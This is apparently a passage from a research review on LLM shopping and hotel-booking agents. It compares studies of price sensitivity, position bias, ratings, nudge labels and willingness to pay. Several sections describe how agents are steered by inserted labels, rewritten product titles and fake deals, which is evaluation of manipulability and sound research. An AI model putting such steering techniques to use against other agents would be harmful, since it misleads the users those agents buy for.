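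The headphone purchases look more convincing, since every pair came from the cheapest quarter. If the agents had bought at random, all four purchases would fall in that quarter only once in 256 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The order of the listings probably explains the pattern, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues mention that an agent's default choice was usually the first option on the screen. GPT-4o mini ranked the search results on every site and was instructed to consider price, value and signs of quality. The system saved each ranking and reused it whenever an agent made the same search.

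As with the hotels, only shuffling the listings would distinguish a frugal agent from one that picks the top item. Without shuffling, some of the apparent frugality may be due to the order GPT-4o mini chose for the listings.

The same purchases would also fit convenience, another value on the list. When Sarah valued convenience, one agent bought the first milk it saw, an ordinary gallon at $4.89. An agent with no guidance could buy the same gallon because it was cheap, appeared first or looked like normal milk.

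Better-controlled experiments do find that agents favour low prices. Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products and randomised the order within each pair. Thirteen of the models were significantly more likely to buy a product when it was the cheaper of the two, by 15 to 34 percentage points. The effect grew when both products had the same rating. For GPT-4o, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues also tested, it rose from 32 to 53 points. When Cherep and colleagues also made the displayed prices equal, the products that had been cheaper lost their advantage. The agents had therefore responded to the price itself and not to something that tends to accompany a low price, such as a plainer design.

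This supports a default preference for cheaper products, but it differs somewhat from the account of Gebreegziabher and colleagues, in which agents choose by price and turn to ratings when price doesn't settle the choice. Cherep and colleagues found that, in most models, a higher rating mattered more than a lower price, and price became decisive when the ratings were equal. GPT-4o gave rating and price almost the same weight, at 34 and 32 points.

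The wording of the baseline may explain some of the difference. Cherep and colleagues stated no preference but asked for the "best" product, which can tilt the choice towards quality in a way that "buy headphones" does not. Running the same pairs with and without the word "best" would show how large the effect is.

### Ratings and conformity

Gebreegziabher and colleagues define conformity as restraint and adherence to social norms. Buying a highly rated pair of shoes is weak evidence of conformity, because ratings also provide information about the shoes. Someone who doesn't care about social approval may still prefer a product that thousands of buyers liked.

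Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) describe two reasons that psychologists distinguish for following others in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. Normative influence is the wish for approval, and informational influence is the assumption that other people's behaviour indicates the right choice. The default that Gebreegziabher and colleagues observed could easily come from informational influence. In their experiment, agents also looked for high ratings both when Sarah valued conformity and when she wanted luxury, and one agent took high ratings as a possible sign of a traditional café. We therefore cannot tell from a highly rated purchase which value led to it.

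Halimeh and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same Browser Use library. The agents shopped for a meal with friends and chose their "preferred product" from a pair in each of six categories. In one condition, one product in each pair, the target, had a label saying it had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half the agents saw the labels on one set of products and half on the other, so the products' own appeal could not explain the result. The agents chose the target 96% of the time with reasoning off and 98% with reasoning set to high, compared with about 50% without labels.

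The reliance on customer opinion is therefore not limited to models from 2024 and 2025, and extra reasoning did not remove it. But agents that follow a claim about customer satisfaction may not be conforming, because it is also a claim about quality. The design also hides any default preference the agents had for one brand of coffee over another, because the label alternated between products and such preferences averaged out.

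A claim about popularity comes closer to testing conformity. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added sentences such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two products with the same price, rating and specifications. They then raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. The price-equivalent of the sentence is the smallest premium g at which this happens:

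PE = smallest g such that S(g) ≤ 1/2

Here S(g) is the share of choices that go to the product with the sentence when that product costs g% more. If agents choose it 60% of the time at a premium of 12% and 40% of the time at 18%, a straight line between the two points crosses 50% at a premium of 15%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the sentence is worth $15.

This measure tests an agent's frugality directly against the influence of a claim. Buecheler and colleagues tested popularity claims, expert endorsements, low-stock warnings and different wordings of the same facts. At equal prices, six of these conditions looked equally strong, each winning at least 95% of choices. But their price-equivalents, the price differences needed to offset them, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An agent that will pay a fifth more because of one sentence is only loosely frugal. However, an agent may treat popularity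 as evidence of quality, so Buecheler and colleagues say that the premium for such claims combines information with presentation.

### The missing rungs

Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that agents might behave differently when instructions are more or less specific, and they call for systematic study of this. Their shoe task gives the agent no guidance, a broad value, or a named preference. It doesn't include a request for "inexpensive shoes" or a $50 limit, so it cannot show how specific a user must be before the agent's default preferences stop affecting its choice.

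Gebreegziabher and colleagues' existing runs could still help test whether frugality is the default. If it is, telling an agent that Sarah is frugal should barely change what it buys, while telling it that she wants luxury should change a great deal. The paper reports price percentiles only for the baseline, but calculating them for the frugality and luxury runs would show how far each instruction moved the agents from that baseline. The persona would still differ between the baseline and guided runs, though not between the two guided conditions.

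## Shop pages with shuffled positions and labels

Shuffling the listings lets a researcher tell an agent that looks for low prices from one that picks the top item. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACES, a mock shop that shows an agent the same products many times while varying their order, prices, ratings and labels. Researchers can then see which of these changes affect what the agent buys.

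### Eight products in a grid

In ACES, an agent looks at a screenshot of eight products, in two rows of four, and puts one in the cart. It can't open product pages for more information. Allouah and colleagues used eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines.

The prompt asks for a "good" product. It says the user hasn't "specified particular requirements", so the agent should judge "what would work well for a typical person". This instruction is at the open-ended end of the specificity range, but an agent that follows it buys what it thinks most people would like, so its choices partly reflect its beliefs about other buyers.

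Allouah and colleagues made 500 random versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products and multiplied each price by a random factor, which fell between 0.74 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time. They varied the number of reviews more widely. They also moved each rating up or down by at most 80% of its distance from five stars, so a product rated 4.5 could appear with any rating from 4.1 to 4.9. They marked one to four listings "Sponsored" and one of the others "Overall Pick", and gave one of the rest a low-stock label such as "Only 3 Remaining".

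They then fitted a logit choice model with this utility:

utility = place + labels + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(reviews) + product constant

The product constant accounts for whatever stays the same from page to page, such as the brand and the picture. The price weight β₁ therefore measures the effect of the same stapler costing more on one page than on another. With eight options, the probability of buying a product is e^(its utility) divided by the sum of e^(utility) over all eight.

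The full experiment covered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning. Allouah and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, in a poster also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and report effects in the same directions.

### What a place on the page is worth

GPT-4.1 has a weight of 1.045 for the top row, compared with the bottom row, and 1.122 for the first column, compared with the last. Adding the two gives the advantage of the top left corner over the bottom right:

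e^(1.045 + 1.122) = e^2.167 ≈ 8.7

If the same stapler appeared in both corners, GPT-4.1 would be about 8.7 times as likely to buy the one at the top left. The table shows the share of purchases the weights imply for each position on a page of eight identical products. Without position effects, each share would be 12.5%.

| Agent | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
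| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favour the top row, but only GPT-4.1 favours the top-left corner, where English readers start. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row. Researchers therefore can't correct for position by assuming that models favour the first position most.

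If a shop listed products from cheapest to most expensive, an agent that had GPT-4.1's position effects but ignored price would buy the cheapest product 37% of the time and one of the four cheapest 74% of the time. An observer could easily conclude that the agent was frugal. If the shop reversed the order, the same agent would seem to prefer expensive products. Shuffling puts each product in each position about 62 times in 500 pages, so this agent's estimated price weight would be near zero.

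The actual price weights were about −1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and −2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so all three models really did favour cheaper products. Dividing one weight by another gives the value of a place in money, as it did for hotels. Because this equation uses the logarithm of price, the answer is a percentage:

price rise that cancels GPT-4.1's top-row advantage = e^(1.045 / 1.612) − 1 ≈ 91%

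A product in the top row could thus cost almost twice as much as in the bottom row, and GPT-4.1 would be equally likely to choose it. With Claude Sonnet 4, the price could be 113% higher, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17% higher. The larger figures are rough because few of the random price changes were that large.

### Sponsored, recommended or nearly sold out

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of buying a product. The table shows how changing one thing about the listing affects that chance. Italics mark effects that were not statistically significant.

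| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Only X Remaining" label | *9.3%* | *9.1%* | 7.3% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

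The shop's own endorsement, "Overall Pick", affected every model's choices far more than a 10% discount did. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badge at random, so it contained no information about the product. The agents could not know this, and real shops may well give such badges to products that sell well and please buyers. The effect therefore measures how much an agent trusts the shop rather than how much it likes popular products.

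The "Sponsored" label reduced purchases, but sellers usually pay for adverts to get a better place on the page. For GPT-4.1, the label multiplies the odds of a purchase by 0.78, while a move to the top row multiplies them by 2.84. Someone who studied real purchases without separating the effects of label and position would conclude that the agent prefers sponsored products.

A product's title can also affect how often agents buy it. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category to appeal to AI shoppers, without inventing features, and then repeated the same 200 shuffles. Across the eight categories and three shopping models, 75% of the new titles made no significant difference, but the rest produced large gains. When a desk pad's title was changed to begin with "Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof", its share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by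 21.8 percentage points. The same title raised its share by about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no significant effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that seems to prefer a brand by default may therefore be responding to how the brand's listing is written.

### An option that beats all the others

An agent that buys the more expensive of two products may have a reason, such as a better rating. Allouah and colleagues removed such reasons by showing eight copies of one listing and making one copy slightly cheaper or better rated. They kept the prompt open. The table shows how often each of seven models chose one of the other copies. An agent choosing at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

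| Agent | 1% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models from the same company usually made fewer mistakes, although Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better rating four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. In another version, every copy had a different price, with a standard deviation of 30 cents. Allouah and colleagues report that varying all the prices reduced errors, but Claude Sonnet 4's error rate rose to 8.3%, from 0.5% when only one copy was discounted by 1%. Finding the lowest of eight prices may be harder than spotting the one price that is different.

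These mistakes matter for studies of default preferences because an agent that overlooks a better rating will seem not to care about ratings. But the agents' explanations suggest that poor reading was not always the cause. Some agents treated all the copies as identical, others mentioned the cheaper copy but dismissed it as a display error or a temporary discount, and a few said they had chosen the standard price. If the explanations that mention price are accurate, those agents saw the lower price and still didn't choose it.

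### From a fixed budget to an open request

ACES also varies, to some extent, how specific the instructions are. Its most specific prompts state a budget, a colour or a brand that only one of the eight products fits, such as a fitness watch for under $25, a pink stapler or Colgate toothpaste. The products' positions are still random. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models never failed these tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials. Position on the page therefore had almost no effect when the prompt stated a clear requirement.

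Allouah and colleagues also tested two modified prompts that fall between these tasks and the open request in specificity. The first tells the agent to ignore position and judge products only by title, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". The second adds "The user is price sensitive." to that instruction. They never tested the added sentence on its own, but comparing the two prompts isolates its effect.

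That sentence made GPT-4.1's price weight about five times as large, from −1.75 to −9.24, and roughly tripled the weights of the other two models. The weights on ratings fell by half or more. The "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its influence on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and most of its influence on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Any of the eight products was still an acceptable choice, since a price-sensitive user might pay extra for a better lamp, but the agents now knew that the user cared about price.

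The table shows how the top row's advantage changed, first as a multiplier on the odds of a purchase and then as the price difference that would cancel it. All the figures come from September 2025, so the open-prompt column differs slightly from the August results above.

| Agent | Measure | Open prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Odds | × 3.5 | × 2.8 | × 1.8 |
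| | Price | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| GPT-4.1 | Odds | × 2.9 | × 2.7 | × 1.9 |
| | Price | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Odds | × 1.9 | × 1.5 | × 0.8 |
| | Price | +40% | +23% | −3% |

Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its influence. Allouah and colleagues found a significant reduction only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their standard errors suggest that the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was also larger than chance would usually produce. The instruction also had side effects. It named the attributes the agent should use, and all three models then gave more weight to the number of reviews. It qualified its mention of labels with "perhaps", and the "Overall Pick" label lost some of its influence.

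Position effects also persisted under the price instruction, but their size differs between the two measures in the table. GPT-4.1 was still 1.9 times as likely to buy a product from the top row as an identical one below it. The monetary value of that advantage, however, fell from 75% of the price to 7%, because the model had become much more sensitive to price. A price-sensitive user would therefore seldom lose much money to position, but among sellers with similar prices, position could still decide who makes the sale.

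The user's requirements fit either one product or all eight, so levels of specificity in between are untested. A budget that fits only three products would show whether position still influences which of them the agent chooses.

Allouah and colleagues also replaced the screenshot with a text list and found that the position effects did not come from the way models read images. Claude Sonnet 4 was 7.5 times as likely to buy the first product in the list as an identical one in eighth place. With both instructions added, that ratio fell to about 3.2, and GPT-4.1's preference for first place disappeared.

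In the text version, "Overall Pick" raised a 10% chance of purchase to between 56% and 73%, a much larger increase than with screenshots. The text format may not be the only cause. With screenshots, the agents had to explain their reasoning before buying, but in the text version they had to give the product number first and a brief reason afterwards. A label may have more influence on an agent that answers before it has compared the products.

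### Pages altered on their way to the agent

ACES is a simple shop that its makers control completely. ABxLab, a framework by Cherep and colleagues, instead sits between a website and the agent and changes each page before the agent sees it. It can replace a price or insert a sentence below a product's title, and the agent then scrolls, switches tabs and clicks as it would on the original site.

The agents read text from a copy of an online shop and saw no images. Each pair of products came from the same category, and each product had its own tab. Before pairing the products, Cherep and colleagues removed multipacks and titles with promotional phrases such as "top-rated". The prices in a pair differed by at most 50% and the ratings by at most 10 points out of 100.

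They also tested ten nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer a choice without removing any option. Each nudge was a sentence that cited experts or other buyers, suggested scarcity, warned of a drawback or made an offer. The sentence appeared on one product, on the other or on neither, so 50 product pairs and ten sentences made 1,500 trials for each of the 17 models.

Cherep and colleagues then repeated the experiment twice, removing the usual reasons for a choice one at a time. They first used new pairs with equal ratings, then also used ABxLab to make the prices equal.

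### Order matters most between equals

With the original pairs, only four of the 17 models reacted significantly to the order in which they saw the products. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to buy a product when it saw that product first, so it bought the first product about 94% of the time. Ratings and prices hardly affected its choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to buy a product when it saw that product first.

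In most of the other models, order effects grew as the products became more alike, but in GPT-5, o3 and Llama 4 Scout they shrank. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the chance of buying a product changed when the agent saw it first. Italics again mark effects that were not significant.

| Agent | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *−2.0* | −10.5 | −47.4 |
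| GPT-4o | *−10.0* | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | *−9.2* | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | *+7.7* | −6.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | *−2.1* | *−5.1* |
| o3 | *+13.4* | *−1.2* | *−4.1* |

With equal ratings, 13 of the 17 models had a significant order effect, and all of these except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product shown second. On a specificity ladder, position could therefore matter more with a detailed request than with a vaguer one if the detailed request leaves only products that are nearly the same. In the New York example, an agent choosing between B and F may rely on list order more than an agent choosing among all six hotels.

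The preference for the second product may come partly from the task itself. An agent that has just read the second page can buy that product immediately but has to switch tabs to buy the first, and the instructions told agents to avoid unnecessary actions. Adding a third step that takes every agent to a neutral page before it chooses would remove this shortcut. The first product viewed was also always in the right-hand tab, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of viewing order from that of tab position.

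More reasoning reduces some of these effects. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affected agents' final choices mainly when they used less reasoning effort. More effort also reduced the disadvantage of middle positions in every model that showed it. ACES, which excluded extended reasoning, may therefore overstate how much position affects agents that do reason. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a reasoning model, still had one of the largest order effects when ratings and prices were equal.

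### Ratings, labels and fake deals

With the original pairs, 15 of the 17 models were significantly more likely to buy the better-rated product, by 21 to 81 points. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93.

The inserted sentences followed a similar pattern. On average, a sentence moved o3's choices by 8 points with the original pairs, 19 with equal ratings and 48 when prices were equal too. For GPT-4o, the effects were 31, 34 and 62 points. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents use a hierarchy of rules, choosing by rating first, by price if the ratings are equal, and by label if the prices are equal too. GPT-4o fits this only loosely, because the sentences already had a large effect on its choices when the ratings and prices differed.

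The most effective sentence described the product as a top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. The next most effective were "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and then a claim that the product was a best seller. A Wirecutter recommendation is evidence of quality, and a free second item is worth money, at least to someone who wants two. But agents also responded strongly to the free item when one was probably enough. With equal ratings and prices, the offer raised purchases of durable goods such as mirrors and cameras by 49 points, compared with 58 for food and deodorant.

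Instructions change the effect of labels much more than the effect of position. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations nearly vanished and occasionally reversed. A model can easily connect this instruction with a sentence on the page. The text on the page never gives position as a reason to buy, which may be why telling an agent to ignore position has so little effect.

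Newer agents still fall for suspicious labels and prices. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) tested nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. Only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. If every model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. An agent that really prefers to save money should avoid an offer that is too good to be true, so buying one is poor evidence of frugality.

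### Cheaper by any amount

To test how much the size of a difference affects an agent's choice, Cherep and colleagues assembled another set of pairs with small, medium and large differences in price and similar ratings, and did the reverse for ratings. The size of the difference had little effect, and which product was cheaper mattered more. Once a product was clearly cheaper, a further reduction made agents only slightly more likely to buy it, and even a price twice as high had a modest additional effect.

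This is a problem for estimating willingness to pay. Suppose an agent always books hotel F at $195 over hotel B at $240 because F is cheaper. If it considers only which hotel is cheaper, and not by how much, it would also book F at $239, giving up 0.4 points of guest score to save one dollar. That is a poor bargain for most travellers. A logit model that includes price in dollars would still produce an estimate of how much the agent will pay per point, but the estimate would depend on which price gaps the researcher tested.

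ACES does not contradict this, although its equation assumes that a larger price gap always has a larger effect. Its weights summarise many comparisons among eight products and could be an average over a series of abrupt switches. The tests with eight copies of a listing suggest that some price gaps are too small to affect a model's choice, since some models responded to a 10% discount but not to a 1% discount. To find out whether an agent weighs price or only checks which option is cheaper, a researcher has to vary the size of the gap and plot the choices before fitting an equation.

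A small experiment with 20 sets of three products gave similar results. The highest-rated product gained between 74 and 98 points across the six models tested. For o3, the gain was 98 points, and the rating determined nearly every choice.

### Thirty people and seventeen models

Cherep and colleagues also gave the original 1,500 trials to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. A better rating raised the chance of a purchase by 5 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4 and a nudge by 9.9. Only the nudge effect was statistically significant. Seeing a product first made a difference of 4 percentage points.

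They conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension. The average across the four effects was about 7 points for people, 13 for the least sensitive model and 31 for Claude Sonnet 4. But the conclusion doesn't hold for every effect, since GPT-4.1 Nano reacted to price and nudges less than people did because it nearly always bought the first product.

The comparison is also between a group of people and a single model that makes the same kind of choice 1,500 times. If half the people always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though price decided every purchase. The results therefore show that a crowd of people is less predictable than one model, but not that any particular person is less sensitive to price than GPT-5. The difference still matters in a market, because a label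 that sways one widely used agent could sway purchases for all its users at once.

For a fair comparison, a researcher would need enough choices from each person to estimate that person's own weights. With 50 choices spread over ten nudges and 50 different pairs, those estimates would be very rough.

### Which control removes which explanation

The controls in these two experiments rule out different explanations for why an agent might usually buy the cheaper product, but most of them leave at least one other explanation possible.

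| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the positions | Cheap products were in a favoured place | Cheap products differ in brand or design |
| Change the price of the same listing | Cheap products differ in brand or design | The agent only checks which price is lower |
| Vary the size of the price gap | The agent only checks which price is lower | The agent guesses that the user wants to save money |
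| Assign labels at random | Cheap products had more attractive labels | The agent treats a discount label as a low price |
| Give both products the same rating | Cheap products had better ratings | Price matters only as a tie-breaker |
| Remove promotional words from titles | A slogan attracted the agent | Ordinary wording attracted it |

A test with one clearly better option belongs beside all of these, to check that the agent notices a lower price at all.

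Shuffling keeps position from distorting the estimated preference, but position can still decide what a model buys. GPT-4.1 Nano bought the first product about 94% of the time, so even with shuffling, very little variation is left for price or rating to explain, as with the models that proved unusable in Kireyev's hotel tasks. Even a model with a clear preference on average may buy something else on a real page, where the products stay in the shop's order. Researchers therefore need to report the position effect alongside the preference, in the same units if possible. For example, a user can better interpret a preference for cheaper products if they know that a place in the top row outweighs a price difference of 91%.

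## Hotel bookings that reveal a trade-off between price and quality

We can know that an agent favours cheaper products without knowing how much quality it will give up to save money. Kireyev measured this trade-off in 28 models from eight providers, ranging from open models with under a billion parameters to GPT-5.4.

### 3,600 tasks and no rule for choosing

The benchmark uses 179 real New York hotels, with one to five stars and prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each task shows two or three of them as plain-text cards listing ten attributes. A hotel's stars, neighbourhood, chain and amenities stay the same across tasks. Its price, room type, cancellation policy and breakfast offer change each time it appears, with the price staying within the range listed on booking sites. Its guest score varies by up to 0.2 points and its number of reviews by up to 10%.

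Kireyev sampled 450 pairs of hotels, showing each pair four times, and 300 sets of three, showing each set six times. This made 3,600 tasks, and the models answered each one in two orders.

The model has to book one night in New York and answer with a single letter. The prompt gives no budget, purpose or rule for choosing, so any hotel is acceptable. It also doesn't mention a user, so the model could be choosing for an imagined client, an average traveller or nobody in particular. ACES, by contrast, told agents to judge what would suit a typical person.

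### The booking equation

The main analysis uses the pairs. The probability that a model books hotel A over hotel B is:

P(A) = σ( c + f(price of A) − f(price of B) + γ · (x_A − x_B) )

- σ is the logit formula from the New York example, which turns a difference in utility into a probability.
- c is the advantage of being listed first.
- f(price) is what the price contributes to a hotel's utility.
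- x is the list of other attributes, such as stars and guest score, and γ is the list of their weights. The dot means that each difference is multiplied by its weight and the results are added.

Kireyev tried three versions of f. The linear version assumes that every extra dollar matters equally, while the logarithmic version, f(price) = β ln(price), assumes that every extra percent does. The third version estimates a separate effect for each tenth of the price distribution, without assuming a shape for f.

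In the logarithmic version, GPT-5.4 has the strongest price weight, −7.02, and Qwen3 30B-A3B has the weakest significant one, −0.40. Doubling a hotel's price multiplies the odds of booking it by e^(β ln 2), where β is the price weight. This factor is about 0.008 for GPT-5.4 and 0.76 for Qwen3 30B-A3B.

### Models that follow the list

Before estimating preferences, Kireyev checked how often each model picked the hotel listed earlier. A model with no position effect would pick it 50% of the time. He excluded models that picked it less than 15% or more than 85% of the time and called them position-locked.

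| Position-locked model | Picked the earlier hotel |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% |

The exact cutoff made no difference, because the next-highest rate was 80.7%, for Mistral-Nemo 12B. The other 22 models had milder leanings, and the Qwen3 models that passed the screen mostly favoured the hotel listed later.

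Counterbalancing can't recover a preference from a model that always books the first hotel. When each pair is shown in both orders, such a model books each hotel once, so every attribute gets a weight of zero. The model then looks indifferent, as Buecheler and colleagues also warn. In their experiment with headphones, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product about 97% of the time.

The locked models gave valid answers to every two-hotel task. Kireyev also reran them at a temperature of 0.7, which lets a model sometimes produce a less probable word. Four still chose the first hotel in 89% to 99% of cases. Qwen3 0.6B fell to 52%, which would pass the screen, but its choices hardly followed price or quality either. A rate near 50% can therefore come from noise as well as from careful reading.

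Whether a model is locked also depends on the task. When Kireyev showed five hotels at once, Llama 3.1 8B took the first one 61% of the time and had a clear price weight of −1.81. Llama 3.2 3B passed his screen with a rate of 66% or less. But Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* that the same model always took the first option when choosing between rooms at a Hong Kong hotel.

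### Decisiveness and direction

Among the 23 models that passed, those with a large weight on price also tended to have a large weight on guest scores. Taken literally, this would mean that the models most sensitive to price were also the most sensitive to quality.

The explanation is decisiveness, which enlarges every weight at once, as it did for the second agent in the New York example. If s stands for how consistently a model chooses, then every estimated weight is s times an underlying weight. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, discuss the same pattern in consumers, whose weights can all rise or fall together because some people choose more randomly than others. Dividing one weight by another removes s:

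(s × quality weight) / (s × price weight) = quality weight / price weight

The table gives the weights for seven models. The review weights are rounded, and the last column converts the ratio into dollars.

| Model | Price weight | Review weight | Willingness to pay for one review point (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | −5.71 | 1.6 | $68 ($59–78) |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | 3.0 | $107 ($94–121) |
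| Qwen3 4B | −1.59 | 0.8 | $127 ($109–147) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | 2.6 | $139 ($122–157) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | 4.0 | $222 ($203–246) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | 4.9 | $500 ($446–572) |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | 3.3 | $1,071 ($819–1,574) |

GPT-5.4's price and review weights are both about four times as large as Qwen3 4B's, so the two models make nearly the same trade-off, and their intervals overlap. GPT-5.4 Nano has a larger review weight than Phi-4 Mini but will pay less than half as much for a review point, because its price weight is much larger.

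Comparing the raw weights without adjusting for decisiveness can change the main conclusion. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, an earlier account of the project, made that comparison and concluded that picking an agent was "not really a choice between 'quality chaser' and 'bargain hunter'". After Kireyev divided out decisiveness, the models differed about sixteenfold in how they traded off price and quality.

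More capable models tended to be more decisive. Across 18 models, scores on a public capability index had a correlation of 0.63 with decisiveness but no significant correlation with willingness to pay. Kireyev measured decisiveness by how well the equation predicted a model's bookings, so a model could look indecisive if it consistently chose hotels by a factor the equation leaves out. For example, this might happen to a model that always favoured certain neighbourhoods, because he included neighbourhood only in a check on the brand results.

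### What a review point is worth

Kireyev's formula for willingness to pay is:

WTP = (review weight / size of price weight) × reference price

For GPT-5.4 and a $250 room, this gives:

(3.0 / 7.02) × $250 ≈ $107

The formula needs a reference price because the logarithmic version gives the value of a review point as a percentage of the room's price. For GPT-5.4, that value is about 43%, or $43 for a $100 room and $257 for a $600 room. Changing the reference price multiplies every model's dollar figure by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

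The formula is accurate only for small improvements. In the logarithmic equation, the price increase that exactly offsets a full review point for GPT-5.4 is $250 × (e^(3.0 / 7.02) − 1), or about $133. The same calculation for Phi-4 Mini gives almost $18,000, more than ten times the price of the most expensive room in the benchmark. The formula's figure of $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini is best read as a sign that price hardly affects the model's choices compared with reviews.

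The weights also explain the booking described at the start, where GPT-5.4 chose the voco at $148 with a score of 8.0 and Phi-4 Mini chose the Kimpton at $281 with a score of 8.2. The logarithms of the two prices differ by 0.64. Considering only price and guest score, the voco's advantage in utility is:

- GPT-5.4: (7.02 × 0.64) − (3.0 × 0.2) ≈ 3.9
- Phi-4 Mini: (0.76 × 0.64) − (3.3 × 0.2) ≈ −0.2

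GPT-5.4 would therefore book the voco about 98% of the time, while Phi-4 Mini would choose the Kimpton slightly more often than the voco, even without counting the Kimpton's extra star.

The linear version better fits the choices of the eight most price-sensitive models, including GPT-5.4. Using linear prices for every model moves none of them more than three places in the ranking, but it nearly doubles the gap between the highest and lowest willingness to pay, from about 16-fold to 31-fold.

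### Different models, different bills

Kireyev could estimate both weights well for 20 models. Their willingness to pay for one review point ranged from $68 to $1,071, with a median of $269. It could vary widely even within a model family, from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano. A developer who switched to a smaller version to save on computing costs could get an agent that spends more on hotels.

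On the same pairs, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. These averages partly reflect how decisive each model is, since a model that chose at random would pay the average listed price regardless of its preferences. Among the most decisive models, the averages still ranged from $247 to $346, a gap about two-thirds as large.

Some models seem to treat a very low price as a sign of poor quality. Other things being equal, GPT-5.4 Nano preferred rooms in the second-cheapest tenth of prices to rooms in the cheapest tenth (under about $120). Several other models showed the same pattern more weakly. A single price weight for these models therefore combines a preference for spending less with doubts about very cheap rooms.

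### A preference for chains

Kireyev also compared five hotel chains with independent hotels of similar price and quality. Eleven of the 23 models favoured all five chains. Claude Haiku 4.5 spread its preference fairly evenly across the chains, but GPT-5.4 favoured Wyndham with a weight of 2.17, which makes its odds of booking a Wyndham hotel almost nine times its odds of booking a comparable independent one.

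Part of the preference for chains was a preference for location. When Kireyev added neighbourhood to the equation, the number of models that favoured all five chains fell from eleven to seven, and GPT-5.4's Wyndham weight fell to 1.23, which corresponds to odds of about 3.4 to 1.

The Wyndham group contains only five properties. The earlier account suggested that one of them, the Wyndham New Yorker near Penn Station, was responsible for the effect. Kireyev later removed each property in turn, and the weight stayed between 2.07 and 2.38. But the earlier account lists a Best Western Plus among the five, and Best Western is a separate company. The result is better evidence that GPT-5.4 favors these particular hotels than that it favors the Wyndham brand.

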